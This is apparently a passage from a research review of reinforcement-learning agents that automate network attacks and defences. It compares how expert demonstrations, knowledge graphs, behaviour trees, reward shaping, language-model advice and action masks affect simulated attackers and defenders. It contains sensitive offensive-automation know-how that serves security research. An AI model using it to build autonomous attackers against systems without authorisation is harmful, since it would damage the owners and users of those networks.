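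The real target was Metasploitable2, a virtual machine that its makers filled with weaknesses for security practice. The baseline was DeepExploit, an existing tool based on A3C, a version of A2C that trains several copies of the agent in parallel. Chen and colleagues also tested DPPO, a parallel version of PPO, and trained both algorithms for 200,000 episodes, with and without demonstrations.

All four agents' rewards levelled off after about 150,000 episodes, so the demonstrations did not make them converge sooner. But during training, A3C with demonstrations gained full control of the machine 75.7 per cent more often than DeepExploit, and DPPO with demonstrations did so 46.5 per cent more often.

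Part of the second improvement came from the change of algorithm. The published differences imply about 890 successes for DeepExploit, 1,170 for plain DPPO and 1,300 for DPPO with demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore added only about 12 per cent to DPPO's successes. They more consistently reduced the time needed to exploit 11 kinds of service, by about 46 per cent with A3C and 47 per cent with DPPO.

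### Advice from vulnerability databases

Expert knowledge is easier to get from public databases of software weaknesses than from human demonstrations. Piplai, Anoruo and colleagues used these databases to build a knowledge graph in *Knowledge Guided Two-player Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Attacks and Defenses* (2022). The graph links weaknesses to the attacks that exploit them and the measures that prevent those attacks. They trained an attacker and a defender together on a 15-node network in CyberBattleSim.

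The knowledge graph makes an agent more likely to pick the recommended action when it explores, and this preference gradually weakens during training. Piplai and colleagues say the method guides both the attacker and the defender, but in their published algorithm it changes only the defender's exploration.

The researchers ran 12 episodes with guidance and 12 without, and reported no repeat runs. The guided agent finished sooner in the early episodes, but the unguided agent was faster in some later ones. The researchers attribute this to the graph affecting only exploration, which becomes rarer as training continues.

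Even the early advantage is weak evidence about attackers, because a short episode may be a win for either side. An episode ends when the attacker controls enough of the network or the defender evicts it. In one early episode, the guidance helped the defender finish sooner. In the paper's other main comparison, the attacker earned a total reward of about 1,708 against the learning defender and 3,608 with no defender, a difference that mostly reflects the effect of having an opponent.

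The same graph also supplied the weaknesses in the simulated network, so its advice probably fit this network better than it would fit a real one, where the databases may be incomplete or out of date.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *ShotFlex*, used similar knowledge to speed up a tree search. Their program looks for the best route through a simulated network to a target host. It assumes that someone has already scanned the hosts, so it only has to choose which weakness to exploit next. At each point in the search, it picks the action with the highest value of

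$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} + w\,P(s,a) - \alpha \cdot \text{depth}$$

$Q(s,a)$ estimates the reward from action $a$. $N$ counts how often the search has visited a state or tried an action, so the second term favours rarely tried actions. $P(s,a)$ is the action's priority, based on prior knowledge. The last term penalises long attacks, and $c$, $w$ and $\alpha$ are fixed weights.

ShotFlex also uses published ratings of how easy each weakness is to exploit, and replaces random trial attacks with ones based on past attack data. Yu and colleagues call this pruning, although the formula ranks actions without removing any.

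Over 10 repetitions, prior knowledge reduced the average search time by about 12 per cent on 5 hosts (from 18.2 to 16.1 milliseconds), 21 per cent on 10 hosts (from 21.6 to 17.1) and 20 per cent on 20 hosts (from 24.3 to 19.5). Search times also varied more with prior knowledge than without it, perhaps because the knowledge did not always help.

Yu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the routes found with and without prior knowledge. This matters because the priority in the formula never decreases, so bad advice could affect the final route as well as the search time. They could have checked this using the exhaustive search they also ran on each network. That search took 77 seconds on 20 hosts but less than 2 milliseconds on 5, where it was faster than ShotFlex.

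### Rewarding each stage of an attack

The clearest evidence that expert knowledge can improve the final policy comes from Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos's *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026). They trained attackers in CAGE 2 against two strong defenders, KEEP and CardiffUni, the winner of the original competition. Neither defender learned during this training.

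Some attackers also had new actions. One floods a host with traffic to disrupt its services. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary exploit.

The expert knowledge is written as a behaviour tree, a branching plan that checks conditions and moves on when each part is complete. If flooding is available, the attacker should first flood at least three hosts to distract the defender. It should then move from the user machines to the enterprise servers and on to the critical server, which it should keep disrupting. The attacker earns rewards for progress through this plan.

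Potteiger and colleagues trained three kinds of attacker with PPO. The first used the original CAGE 2 reward, and the second used the tree's rewards. The third also received the current stage of the plan as an input to its policy. The researchers trained each kind four times, kept the best policy and tested it for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the proportion of steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server.

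| Defender | New actions | Original reward | Tree reward | Tree reward and stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | None | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Flooding | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | Stealth | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Flooding | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| KEEP | Stealth | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

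The tree's rewards made a large difference in seven of the eight cases. Against CardiffUni, success rose from 0.03 to 0.65 even without new actions. The scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, never disrupted the server against either defender.

I think most of this improvement is real, but some of it may come from a change of goal. The original reward also gives the attacker points for controlling other machines, so an agent can earn points without reaching the critical server. The tree is designed around reaching that server, which is also what the test measures. Attackers with the original reward still lowered the defenders' scores, even when they rarely disrupted the server.

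Telling the policy its current stage had a much smaller effect. With both new actions available, it raised final success against KEEP by 14.5 per cent on average but made no clear difference against CardiffUni. The 14.5 per cent gain is over an attacker that already had the tree's rewards, so it doesn't measure the benefit of expert knowledge as a whole.

The best policies differed even less. Knowing the stage raised their success against KEEP from 0.60 to 0.63 but lowered it against CardiffUni from 0.73 to 0.67. Knowing the stage may therefore make good training runs more common without improving the best ones, although four runs are too few to be confident.

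Expert rewards helped only when the attacker had actions that could work against this defender. Without new actions, no attacker disrupted the server, whatever its reward, as the row of zeros for KEEP shows. With the stealthy exploit, the attacker succeeded in 14 per cent of steps using the original reward and 73 per cent using the tree's rewards.

The learned attackers' high success also depended on the defender not being retrained. Potteiger and colleagues retrained the defender, KEEP, against the attackers that knew their stage and the two scripted attackers. The learned attackers' success then fell from 0.43 to 0 with flooding, from 0.71 to 0.08 with stealth, and from 0.63 to 0 with both.

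### Learning from the agent's own successes

Horta and colleagues developed the Kill Chain Catalyst to extract useful rules without a human expert. It records the actions that earned positive rewards, then lines up successful sequences with an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA. Actions that recur in the same positions receive more weight when the agent trains its policy. The policy is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the next action, whereas the other agents use neural networks.

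The test environment was a real server in a software container, and the agents could choose from nine attack techniques. Horta and colleagues compared the catalyst with A2C, DQN, PPO and PPO's forerunner, TRPO. They trained each algorithm 15 times, each time for only 50 episodes of at most 50 steps.

In the first episode, the catalyst averaged 48.7 steps and 33.9 failed attempts, slightly worse than TRPO, which averaged 45.5 steps and 29.3 failures. The catalyst then improved quickly and settled at 10.7 steps and 1.4 failures. None of the other algorithms settled at an acceptable level, and they averaged between 45 and 50 steps per attack over all of training.

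In a second experiment, Horta and colleagues fixed one of the server's weaknesses halfway through training, so the agents had to find a different route. The catalyst averaged 19.0 steps over the whole experiment, compared with 31.7 for PPO, the next best. After the fix, it also improved faster than the others, but no algorithm fully settled in the remaining 25 episodes.

This shows that the catalyst needs very little experience to learn, but not that its final policy is better, because the other agents trained for at most 2,500 steps. Even the fastest of Simon and colleagues' PPO agents in StochNASim needed about a million steps.

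PPO averaged 11.6 failures per episode, down from 33.3 in its first episode, but it still took 48 steps. A failed command loses one point, while repeating a command that has no further effect scores zero, so PPO had probably learned to choose actions that lose no points before it learned to find the flag.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the catalyst from that of the random forest. The software can run with the catalyst switched off, but the paper gives no results for that version. The forest alone might account for much of the advantage, because Horta and colleagues chose it for its ability to learn from small amounts of data.

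### Did the baselines get a fair chance?

An untuned baseline can make a new method look good. McFadden and colleagues showed this by training PPO defenders in MiniCAGE with four groups of settings, 20 times each. Three of the groups each differed from the default in only one number, but this changed the final score drastically. Agents in two groups were still improving when training ended after 2.5 million steps.

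Of the 66 papers in the review, 68 per cent did not fully report their training settings, and 71 per cent did not fully demonstrate that training had converged. The review recommends at least five training runs per method, and 20 or more for stronger claims.

The six studies of attackers differ considerably in how fair their comparisons are:

| Study | Training runs | Baseline | What else differed? |
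|---|---|---|---|
| Zennaro and Erdődi | 20 on the server task, unclear for demonstrations | Same algorithm | Guided agents trained for far fewer episodes |
| Piplai and colleagues | No repeats reported | DQN | The main baseline had no defender |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 on the real machine, best 3 shown | Same settings as the guided agents | Nothing major within each algorithm |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 per network | The same search without prior knowledge | Nothing major |
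| Horta and colleagues | 15 per algorithm | Default settings | The type of policy and the method of exploration |
| Potteiger and colleagues | 4, best policy kept | PPO with the original reward | The goal that the reward encourages |

None of the six papers describes tuning the baseline and the guided agent with equal effort, although Simon and colleagues did this for the agents they compared in StochNASim. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for both agents on the real machine, which is better than tuning only one. But the test still isn't fully fair, because demonstrations change the rewards, and the best learning rate may change with them. They also repaired their baseline when DeepExploit's training became unstable, which made the comparison harder for their own method.

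The catalyst had the clearest advantage. Horta and colleagues left the other algorithms at the default settings of a standard software library, but between the two experiments they changed the catalyst's exploration settings and switched on a mode that restarts exploration when the agent gets stuck. They also based the thresholds for "acceptable" performance on values close to the catalyst's results. The difference in steps is too large for the thresholds to explain, but a tuned baseline might have narrowed it.

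Keeping only the best run also favors methods with more variable results. If two methods are equally good on average, the more variable one will usually have the higher best score out of four runs, so it will look better. This could easily explain the small differences between Potteiger and colleagues' two tree-based attackers, but it is much less likely to explain an increase from 0.03 to 0.65.

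Some of the baselines also contain a good deal of expert knowledge. All of Potteiger and colleagues' learned attackers have a single action that advances the attack on a host, from finding its services to exploiting them, escalating privileges and disrupting the server. They therefore never have to learn the order of these steps. A mask also hides hosts they have not discovered. The tree's rewards improved on an agent that already had the steps for attacking an individual machine built in, so the experiment does not measure how much expert knowledge would help an agent that had to learn those steps too.

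## Does it matter who writes the rules, and can rules make an agent worse?

Experiments on expert knowledge usually compare agents that have it with agents that have less or none. These comparisons do not show whether the expertise itself mattered, because rules from someone with no security training might have helped just as much. A researcher could test this by training the same attacker on the same networks several times and changing only the rules. One set would come from a penetration tester who also knows the simulator, another from a person who knows neither security nor the simulator, and a third could be random.

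Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for an attack simulator, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from attackers that followed two versions of one expert plan, from defending agents, and from games and business problems. The evidence that rules can do harm is much stronger than the evidence that experts write better ones.

### Two versions of one expert plan

Li and colleagues came closest with their two reward machines for lateral movement. The five-stage machine adds a search for new nodes to the start of the four-stage one.

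They tested the machines on two of CyberBattleSim's built-in networks. The first is a chain, in which the agent must take over one node after another to reach a flag at the end. The second is a mesh with four flags, only two of which the agent can capture. They trained two kinds of agent with each machine. One, the staged agent, had a separate Q-function for each stage, so its choices depended on how far the attack had got. The other, an ordinary DQN, received the machine's rewards without knowing the current stage. Every agent trained for 100 episodes of up to 1,500 actions and then made 50 test attacks. The table shows how many actions the agents needed per attack.

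| Agent | Chain, training (mean) | Chain, test (mean) | Mesh, training (median) | Mesh, test (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, four stages | 186 | 23 | 225 | 206 |
| Staged, five stages | 104 | 21 | 235 | 211 |
| DQN, four stages | 375 | 30 | 310 | 336 |
| DQN, five stages | 218 | 767 | 276 | 305 |

The extra stage sped up learning on the chain. Averaged over training, the five-stage agent collected about 15 points within the first 80 actions of an attack, compared with 10 for the four-stage agent. By 200 actions the gap had shrunk to 16 points against 15, and in the test the two agents needed almost the same number of actions. On the mesh, neither agent was clearly better. In the test, the five-stage agent's median was slightly higher, but its mean was lower, at 295 actions compared with 329 for the four-stage agent.

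The average of 767 actions is odd. The other agents finished the chain in 20 to 30, so 767 is roughly what we would expect if half of this agent's attacks hit the 1,500-action limit. The same machine trained both the best and the worst agent on the chain. A likely reason is that the machine rewards an escalation only in the right stage, so an agent that can't see the stage may get a point for an action one time and nothing for it the next. But Li and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so this could also have been one unlucky run.

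They conclude that more detailed knowledge leads to better attacks. On the chain, this holds for training speed if the agent can keep track of its stage. The experiment can't show who should write the rules, because the same team wrote both machines from the same catalogue, ATT&CK. It also had no agent without expert knowledge, since even the DQNs learned from the machines' rewards.

### Which decisions should people write down?

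Some attack tools use written rules for one kind of decision and training for another. Lore, a tool from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, automates roughly 6,000 attack techniques, mainly for cyber defence exercises. According to Holm and Helgeson's *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, written rules determine which techniques are possible at a given moment, and trained machine-learning models then rank them. The recommended planner in another tool, CALDERA, also uses rules to put actions in a reasonable order, but it does not account for how valuable each action is.

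This division seems sensible. A person can usually write down the few facts that determine whether a technique is possible, such as whether the attacker holds a password. Ranking techniques is harder because it means weighing each one's chance of success, the time it takes and what it might lead to. With 50 possible techniques there are 1,225 pairs to compare, and the right order changes as the attack proceeds.

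Lore's trained models reportedly compromised about twice as many machines as an expert-built alternative. If both versions used the same techniques and the same rules about what is possible, the whole difference comes from the ranking. Comparisons between Lore and other tools can't isolate the effect of ranking. For example, Lore compromised far more machines than CALDERA in Holm and Helgeson's tests, but the two tools also have different techniques available.

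*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared learned and hand-written decisions more directly, by testing defending agents with Lore as the attacker. The hand-written defender's only rule was to take the defensive step associated with any attack step it observed on a machine. One learned policy consistently did better than this defender in a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for exercises. Both received the same alerts, collected every 30 seconds.

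That is evidence against one very simple rule, which responds to every alert in the same way, even when the alert is probably false or the response would shut down something important. An experienced analyst would write exceptions for such cases, and the learned policy might not have beaten a rule that included them.

### Mined rules against random rules

The most direct comparison of good and bad rules comes from games and driving simulations. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) searched for regularities in the choices of trained DQN policies. In the maze game PAC-Man, for example, a policy had learned not to go north when there was a wall to the north. The researchers then added a small amount of human knowledge, that whatever holds for north should also hold for east, south and west. This turned each rule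 they had found into a family of related rules, which they enforced while the policy played.

The comparison used random rules with the same lengths, the same mix of recommendations and prohibitions, and conditions built from the same values as the mined rules. A rule family counted as useful if it raised the policy's score by a statistically significant amount. In the six PAC-Man levels, 8 to 16 per cent of the mined families were useful, compared with 0 to 4 per cent of the random ones. Mined rules did better in two of the five driving tasks, and random rules did better in the other three. In the highway-merging task, 24 per cent of the random families were useful, compared with 16 per cent of the mined ones.

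Human knowledge about the task beat chance in 8 of 11 cases, but even the sensible rules mostly made no measurable improvement. In the worst case, only 5 per cent of the mined families were useful, which is close to what a test at the 5 per cent level would produce by luck.

Choosing among the rules made a large difference. Tappler and colleagues added useful families of rules one at a time and kept each only if it raised the total score, which left two to five families per policy. The average score rose from 1,024 to 1,269 on the small PAC-Man level and from 48 to 194 in one of the driving tasks. Training the original policies for twice as long produced scores of 1,018 and 74.

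The same procedure would work for attackers, because simulated networks also have symmetries. An agent that has learned to match an exploit to the software on one host should do the same on every other host, and a designer could enforce this and measure the effect. The procedure would also make the rule writer's expertise less important, because if the simulator is fast, testing a hundred amateur rules and keeping the five that help may be cheaper than hiring an expert to write five.

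### When a mask excludes the best action

An action mask limits what an agent can learn, as the three-step attack showed. Stappert and colleagues found that this can both help and harm agents in business problems. One of their tasks was to reorder cars before a paint shop so that the painting line changes colour as rarely as possible. The cars wait in a buffer with several lanes, and at each step the agent stores a car or retrieves one. Agents trained with masks based on rules of thumb learned considerably better policies than agents without masks.

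Another task was to limit a site's peak electricity use by switching equipment off, which the agent could do only a few times per episode. Without a mask, the agent never learned to do this effectively. Random exploration probably used up the switch-offs early in each episode, so the agent had few well-timed ones to learn from. Attack simulators would have the same problem if they allowed each exploit only once per target, as Hoffmann suggests.

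But Stappert and colleagues also found that masks can lower performance if they are too strict and the rule of thumb is not optimal. They describe a more cautious kind of mask. Let $S'$ be the set of states in which someone can prove which action is best. Then

$$m(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \in S' \text{ and } a \text{ is not optimal in } s \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mask forces the best action where people know it and leaves the agent free everywhere else, so it can't exclude the best policy. But $S'$ may be very small. In the three-step attack, a designer can prove that an agent with the stolen credential and one step left should connect to the server. In a network whose layout the agent has not yet discovered, the designer can prove almost nothing, and experts must again rely on rules of thumb.

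A designer can also loosen a mask gradually. When actions are quantities, the designer can do this by raising Stappert and colleagues' threshold $M$, which sets how far the agent may depart from the recommended action. For an attacker, the designer could allow the expert's three favourite actions in each situation, then ten, and check whether the success rate still rises. If it does, the tighter mask was excluding useful actions.

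### When the reward differs from the goal

Rewards can also lead an agent to pursue something other than the goal. The best evidence comes from defending agents, whose task differs from an attacker's in an important way.

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained the winning CAGE 2 defender with altered rewards but judged it by the original score. Both the absolute and relative sizes of the penalties affected the results. They also tried adding positive rewards and a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Curiosity seemed less suited to monitoring a network. The team now regards these results as inconclusive.

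Penalties favor some tactics over others, even when nobody intended it. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that a user host is compromised and 1 point for restoring a host. If the attacker did nothing else with the host, restoring it would be worthwhile only when at least 10 steps remained. This cutoff comes only from the sizes of the two penalties, and no security expert would recommend leaving a host compromised because of it.

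In a larger follow-up, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared such detailed rewards with very simple ones. They used MiniCAGE and Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator in which they arranged 2 to 50 nodes in a line. They trained 25 agents for each setting. Because each reward function has its own scale, they judged all the agents by the number of compromised nodes:

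$$\text{Score}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes partway through step $t$, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at its end. The first number matters because an attacker may take over a node and lose it again within one step, which an ordinary score would not count. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the average for the worst 5 per cent of results.

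| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 | – | – |
| Standard detailed reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the simple reward for a safe network was far better than the detailed one. On a 50-node network where the attacker moved first, all 25 agents trained with the simple reward learned the best possible defence, while none of those trained with detailed rewards did. But when the order of moves was random, every kind of agent did badly on that network, with average scores between 18 and 33.

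The advantage in MiniCAGE is much less certain. The averages of 1.29 and 1.41 are close, and their uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5 per cent of results, the agents with the standard reward did better, 2.02 against 3.11. The agents with the simple reward also allowed more successful attacks on the critical server, 0.28 per episode compared with 0.03. But they kept the attacker almost entirely on user machines, and it gained full control of enterprise hosts 1.31 times per episode instead of 21.80. Which defender is better depends on how much worse an attack on the critical server is than a compromised workstation, and a score that counts every node equally cannot measure that difference.

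A simple reward can be a poor one. Agents that lost a point only when the worst outcome occurred performed worst in both simulators. As such an agent improves, the worst outcome becomes rare, so the agent gets almost no further information to learn from.

The case for giving defenders simple rewards does not extend to attackers. Bates and colleagues point out that the simple reward works partly because every episode begins with the network safe or nearly so. The defender starts at its goal and earns points from the first step by staying there. An attacker starts as far from its goal as possible, so if it is rewarded only for reaching the final target, it may go thousands of episodes without a reward. This probably explains why rewarding each stage of the attack helped Potteiger and colleagues' attackers so much, while detailed rewards seem to have held these defenders back.

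### Rules that contradict each other

A rule that is harmless alone can impair learning when combined with other help. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a simple game without enemies. The advice was to go up whenever the agent is on a ladder, which sounds reasonable. The test was whether the agent learned the three rules that describe good play. It learned all three without help, with reward shaping alone, and with the advice alone, but only two with shaping and advice together.

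The advice is too general, because sometimes an agent on a ladder should go down or step off. The shaped reward then favours one action while the advice favours another, and the agent's experience no longer shows clearly which is better. An attacking agent could face the same conflict if a rule recommended escalating privileges on every captured machine, while the reward deducted points for each action and gave nothing for ordinary machines. The agent would follow the rule and lose points.

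Designers need a way to settle conflicts between rules, and their choice affects the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues' override ignores all the rules when they share no recommended action. Tappler and colleagues treat recommendations and prohibitions differently. If the rules recommend exactly one action, the agent takes it. If they recommend several, the program ignores the recommendations but still blocks every prohibited action, and the agent picks the best of what remains. If every action is prohibited, the agent acts at random.

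For an attacker, keeping the prohibitions when experts disagree seems the better default. Two experts may disagree about which of three exploits to try first and still agree that a Windows exploit is useless against a Linux server. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, their disagreement about the order would also switch off the rule against using Windows exploits on Linux servers.

### Rules that fit only one network

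A rule that works on the training network can fail on others. For example, the rule "attack the machine at this address first" may save a lot of training but become useless once an administrator changes the network's addresses.

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš and colleagues tried to avoid this in NetSecGame by removing addresses from their attacker's view. Their "conceptual" agent describes a network by features such as whether it is internal and how many hosts the agent knows there. The agent chooses an abstract action, and a separate step translates it into an action on a specific address. They trained the agent on five versions of the same scenario with different addresses.

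The agent still relies on hand-written knowledge. Filters remove actions that the designers consider unproductive, and the agent loses 100 points whenever an action leaves the state unchanged and 1 point otherwise. The large penalty is meant to prevent loops, but in a simulator where exploits fail at random, it would also punish good decisions. The agent would lose an average of 20.8 points per attempt with an exploit that works four times out of five, compared with 1 point for a scan that always reveals something.

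A rule that suits real networks can also fail in the simulator. For example, a professional might sensibly avoid repeating an exploit that has just failed against an unchanged machine. In StochNASim, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 regardless of earlier failures, so the agent should retry. Capturing both sensitive hosts takes at least two exploits and two privilege escalations. If only one attack can work for each of these, an agent that may never retry succeeds at most $0.9^4$, or 66 per cent, of the time, while one that retries will nearly always succeed if it has enough steps.

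An experienced penetration tester who doesn't know the simulator could therefore write a rule that makes the agent worse, while a novice who had watched a few simulated attacks would not. This makes an experiment comparing expert and naive rules harder to interpret, because the expert's rules might perform worse in the simulator for reasons that would make them better on a real network.

### Guidance from language models

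Expert time is expensive, so several teams have used large language models to write rewards or give advice. These models are trained on a great deal of text about security but usually have little information about the particular simulator, so they fall somewhere between an expert and a novice. All of the following work concerns defending agents.

*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes rewards that a language model wrote for a defender on a network of 15 hosts. The attacker followed a fixed script. The table shows the immediate reward for each action, with the reward that recurs afterwards in parentheses.

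| Action | Baseline | First proactive version | Second proactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | −5 (−1) | −5 (−1) |
| Place a decoy | −20 (0) | 20 (2) | −5 (−0.5) |
| Remove a decoy | −1 (0) | −10 (−2) | −10 (0) |

The researchers asked for a proactive defender, and the first version changed the 20-point penalty for placing a decoy into a 20-point reward. Placing a decoy and then removing it earns 10 points, not counting recurring rewards, so an agent could gain points by repeating this if the simulator allowed it, whether or not an attacker was present. The researchers then asked for a version that still penalized placing decoys. In that version, placing and removing a decoy loses 15 points. Placing one has the same immediate penalty as doing nothing and a smaller recurring penalty, so the agent still has a reason to place decoys.

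The wording of a request can matter a lot. In response to two requests about the same network, worded differently, the same language model produced rewards that differ by 25 points for one action. Someone who understands reward shaping could spot the problem in the first table within a minute, but someone who doesn't might accept it because decoys are a good idea.

*Ask the Expert* gives the language model a smaller role. The defender first trains without help for 20 batches. After that, the program consults the model once every 10 batches, showing it recent failures and which hosts are compromised. The agent receives a bonus of 0.01 points each time it follows the advice, whereas it loses 10 points for a successful attack on the critical server. Advice about a host expires after a while, and the program returns to its default for that host.

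These precautions limit the damage from bad advice. They may also help explain why the guided defenders had a large lead early in training but, in most cases, only a small one at the end. The usual aim of such work is to get an agent past the early stage. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) proposes adding a teacher because an untrained defender performs badly while it tries the undesirable actions it must learn to avoid. Tholl (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, likewise combines a language model with a learning agent for cyber operations. None of this work compares a language model's rules with those of human experts for an attacking agent.

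### Letting the agent drop the advice

If a rule is useful mainly at the start, it makes sense to withdraw it during training, but the timing matters. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which did not involve computer networks, agents received advice as rules that the program stored and reused. This took much less of the trainer's time than advice about individual states. But agents given only minimal advice ended up behaving worse than plain Q-learning agents, probably because the influence of the advice faded too slowly and they kept following it after it had stopped being useful.

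No fixed schedule for phasing out rules suits both a good rule and a bad one. Suppose the probability of following a rule starts at 100 per cent and shrinks by 1 per cent per episode. The agent still follows the rule 37 per cent of the time after 100 episodes and 5 per cent after 300. If the agent's own policy becomes better than the rule after 50 episodes, the rule will keep lowering the agent's score for a long time. With Zhang and colleagues' faster setting, which shrinks the probability by 20 per cent per episode, the rule would be practically gone after 20 episodes, possibly before an agent facing a long attack had learned anything from it.

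Ideally, the agent would learn for itself whether the advice is worth following. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Here the options are to follow the advice or to follow its own policy. The tests used a 20-by-20 grid with advice that was good, well-meant but sub-optimal, or intended to mislead. Agents using the proposed methods learned faster with good advice and soon ignored the misleading kind.

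Well-meant but mediocre advice was the harder case. A simple method that mostly picks the option with the better record stayed with the advice, because it didn't account for the agent's own policy still improving. Suppose the advice always earns 60 points, while the agent's own policy starts at 0 and would reach 90 with practice. Anyone comparing the two early on would choose the advice, and the agent's policy would never get that practice. Most naive rules for attackers are probably like this advice. They work to some extent, so they are harder to reject than rules that fail outright.

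Another approach is to use advice only when the agent is unsure. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (2019), agents playing Minecraft always had advice available but used it only when they had little confidence in their own choice. This did not fully protect them from bad advice, since accurate advice still led to better results than inaccurate advice. An untrained agent is unsure about almost everything, so it relies on advice most at the start of training, when it is least able to tell whether the advice is good.

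The program can also ask a person for advice only in such situations. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* measures uncertainty by the entropy of the policy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 0.17. In a block-stacking task, agents that got expert advice in high-entropy situations earned higher and more stable rewards than agents that got no advice. A penetration tester could spend an hour on the few situations where the agent is uncertain, instead of writing general rules that may turn out like the one about ladders.

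Advisers can also state how certain they are. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this with artificial advice generated from fixed rules. Advised agents clearly did better than unadvised ones, and the benefit grew with the stated certainty. More advice usually helped too. At one intermediate level of certainty, performance was 43.6 per cent lower when the adviser covered 20 per cent of possible situations rather than all of them. The advice in this test was sound, but if a novice were confident in bad rules, the same mechanism would presumably give those rules more influence.

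Some rules should stay in force even if they lower the score. A company that orders a penetration test may forbid attacks that could interrupt its business, and an agent that learned to ignore that ban would score higher but be unusable. Holm and Helgeson left another attack tool's ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining modules out of their tests because they were irrelevant and possibly harmful. In Lore, an operator generally schedules disruptive actions by hand.

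## Do the learned attacks work on unseen networks and real machines?

Some learned attacks fail when an administrator renumbers the network, while others work on virtual machines running real software. Researchers have tested most agents only in a simulator, often on the same problem the agents trained on, so nobody knows whether their attacks would work elsewhere. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* calls training and testing on one problem "singleton testing".

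### New addresses on a familiar network

Ondřej and colleagues tested the smallest change in their NetSecGame experiments. Each agent starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to break into a separate server network, find certain data and copy it to a machine on the internet. The researchers made six versions of this network that differ only in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines and subnets. The agents trained on five versions and then attacked the sixth.

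| Agent | Success on the sixth version | Average steps | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6% | 98 | – |
| DQN (two variants) | 2–3% | 98–99 | 5,000 |
| Double DQN with text encoder | 0% | 100 | not given |
| Reptile | 3% | 99 | 100,000 |
| MAML | 40% | 85 | 100,000 |
| Conceptual Q-learning | 66% | 67 | 331,000 |
| LLM-BERT | 52% | 58 | – |
| ReAct | 95% | 31 | – |

Companies routinely reassign network addresses. The machines keep the same weaknesses and connections, so the attack is unchanged and a human tester would hardly notice. But if a policy has tied its value estimates to particular addresses, every situation on the renumbered network is new to it.

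The clearest failure on an unseen network was that of the double DQN, a version of DQN that uses a second neural network to curb overestimated values. It won every attack on its five training networks and none on the sixth. The agent received the state as text, which a pretrained language encoder turned into a list of numbers. When the researchers encoded states from one network under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters, so the agent had no way to recognise a familiar situation under new addresses. A later part of the paper also gives its success on a familiar network as zero, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

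The ordinary DQNs' results are harder to explain, because their input contained no addresses. It had 12 hand-designed features, such as the number of services on the target and whether the agent already controlled it. DQNs trained and tested on a single network won 25 and 35 per cent of attacks, compared with 2 to 3 per cent on the sixth version. Part of the problem may be that the agents took no random actions during the tests. On the single network, success had been about 50 per cent during training, when an occasional random action could still get the agent out of a loop.

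MAML and Reptile used the same 12 features but could keep learning on the test network. Both are meta-learning methods, which look for starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Before its test, the MAML agent practised on the sixth version for 150 episodes. A simulator makes this easy by resetting after every attempt, but a real intruder would have to make 150 attempts on the target without anyone responding.

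The conceptual agent, which sees general descriptions instead of addresses, did best of the RL agents, averaging 65.5 per cent over 100 random seeds. Four of its five training runs had reached 95 per cent on familiar networks, so removing the addresses did not fully prevent the drop on unseen networks.

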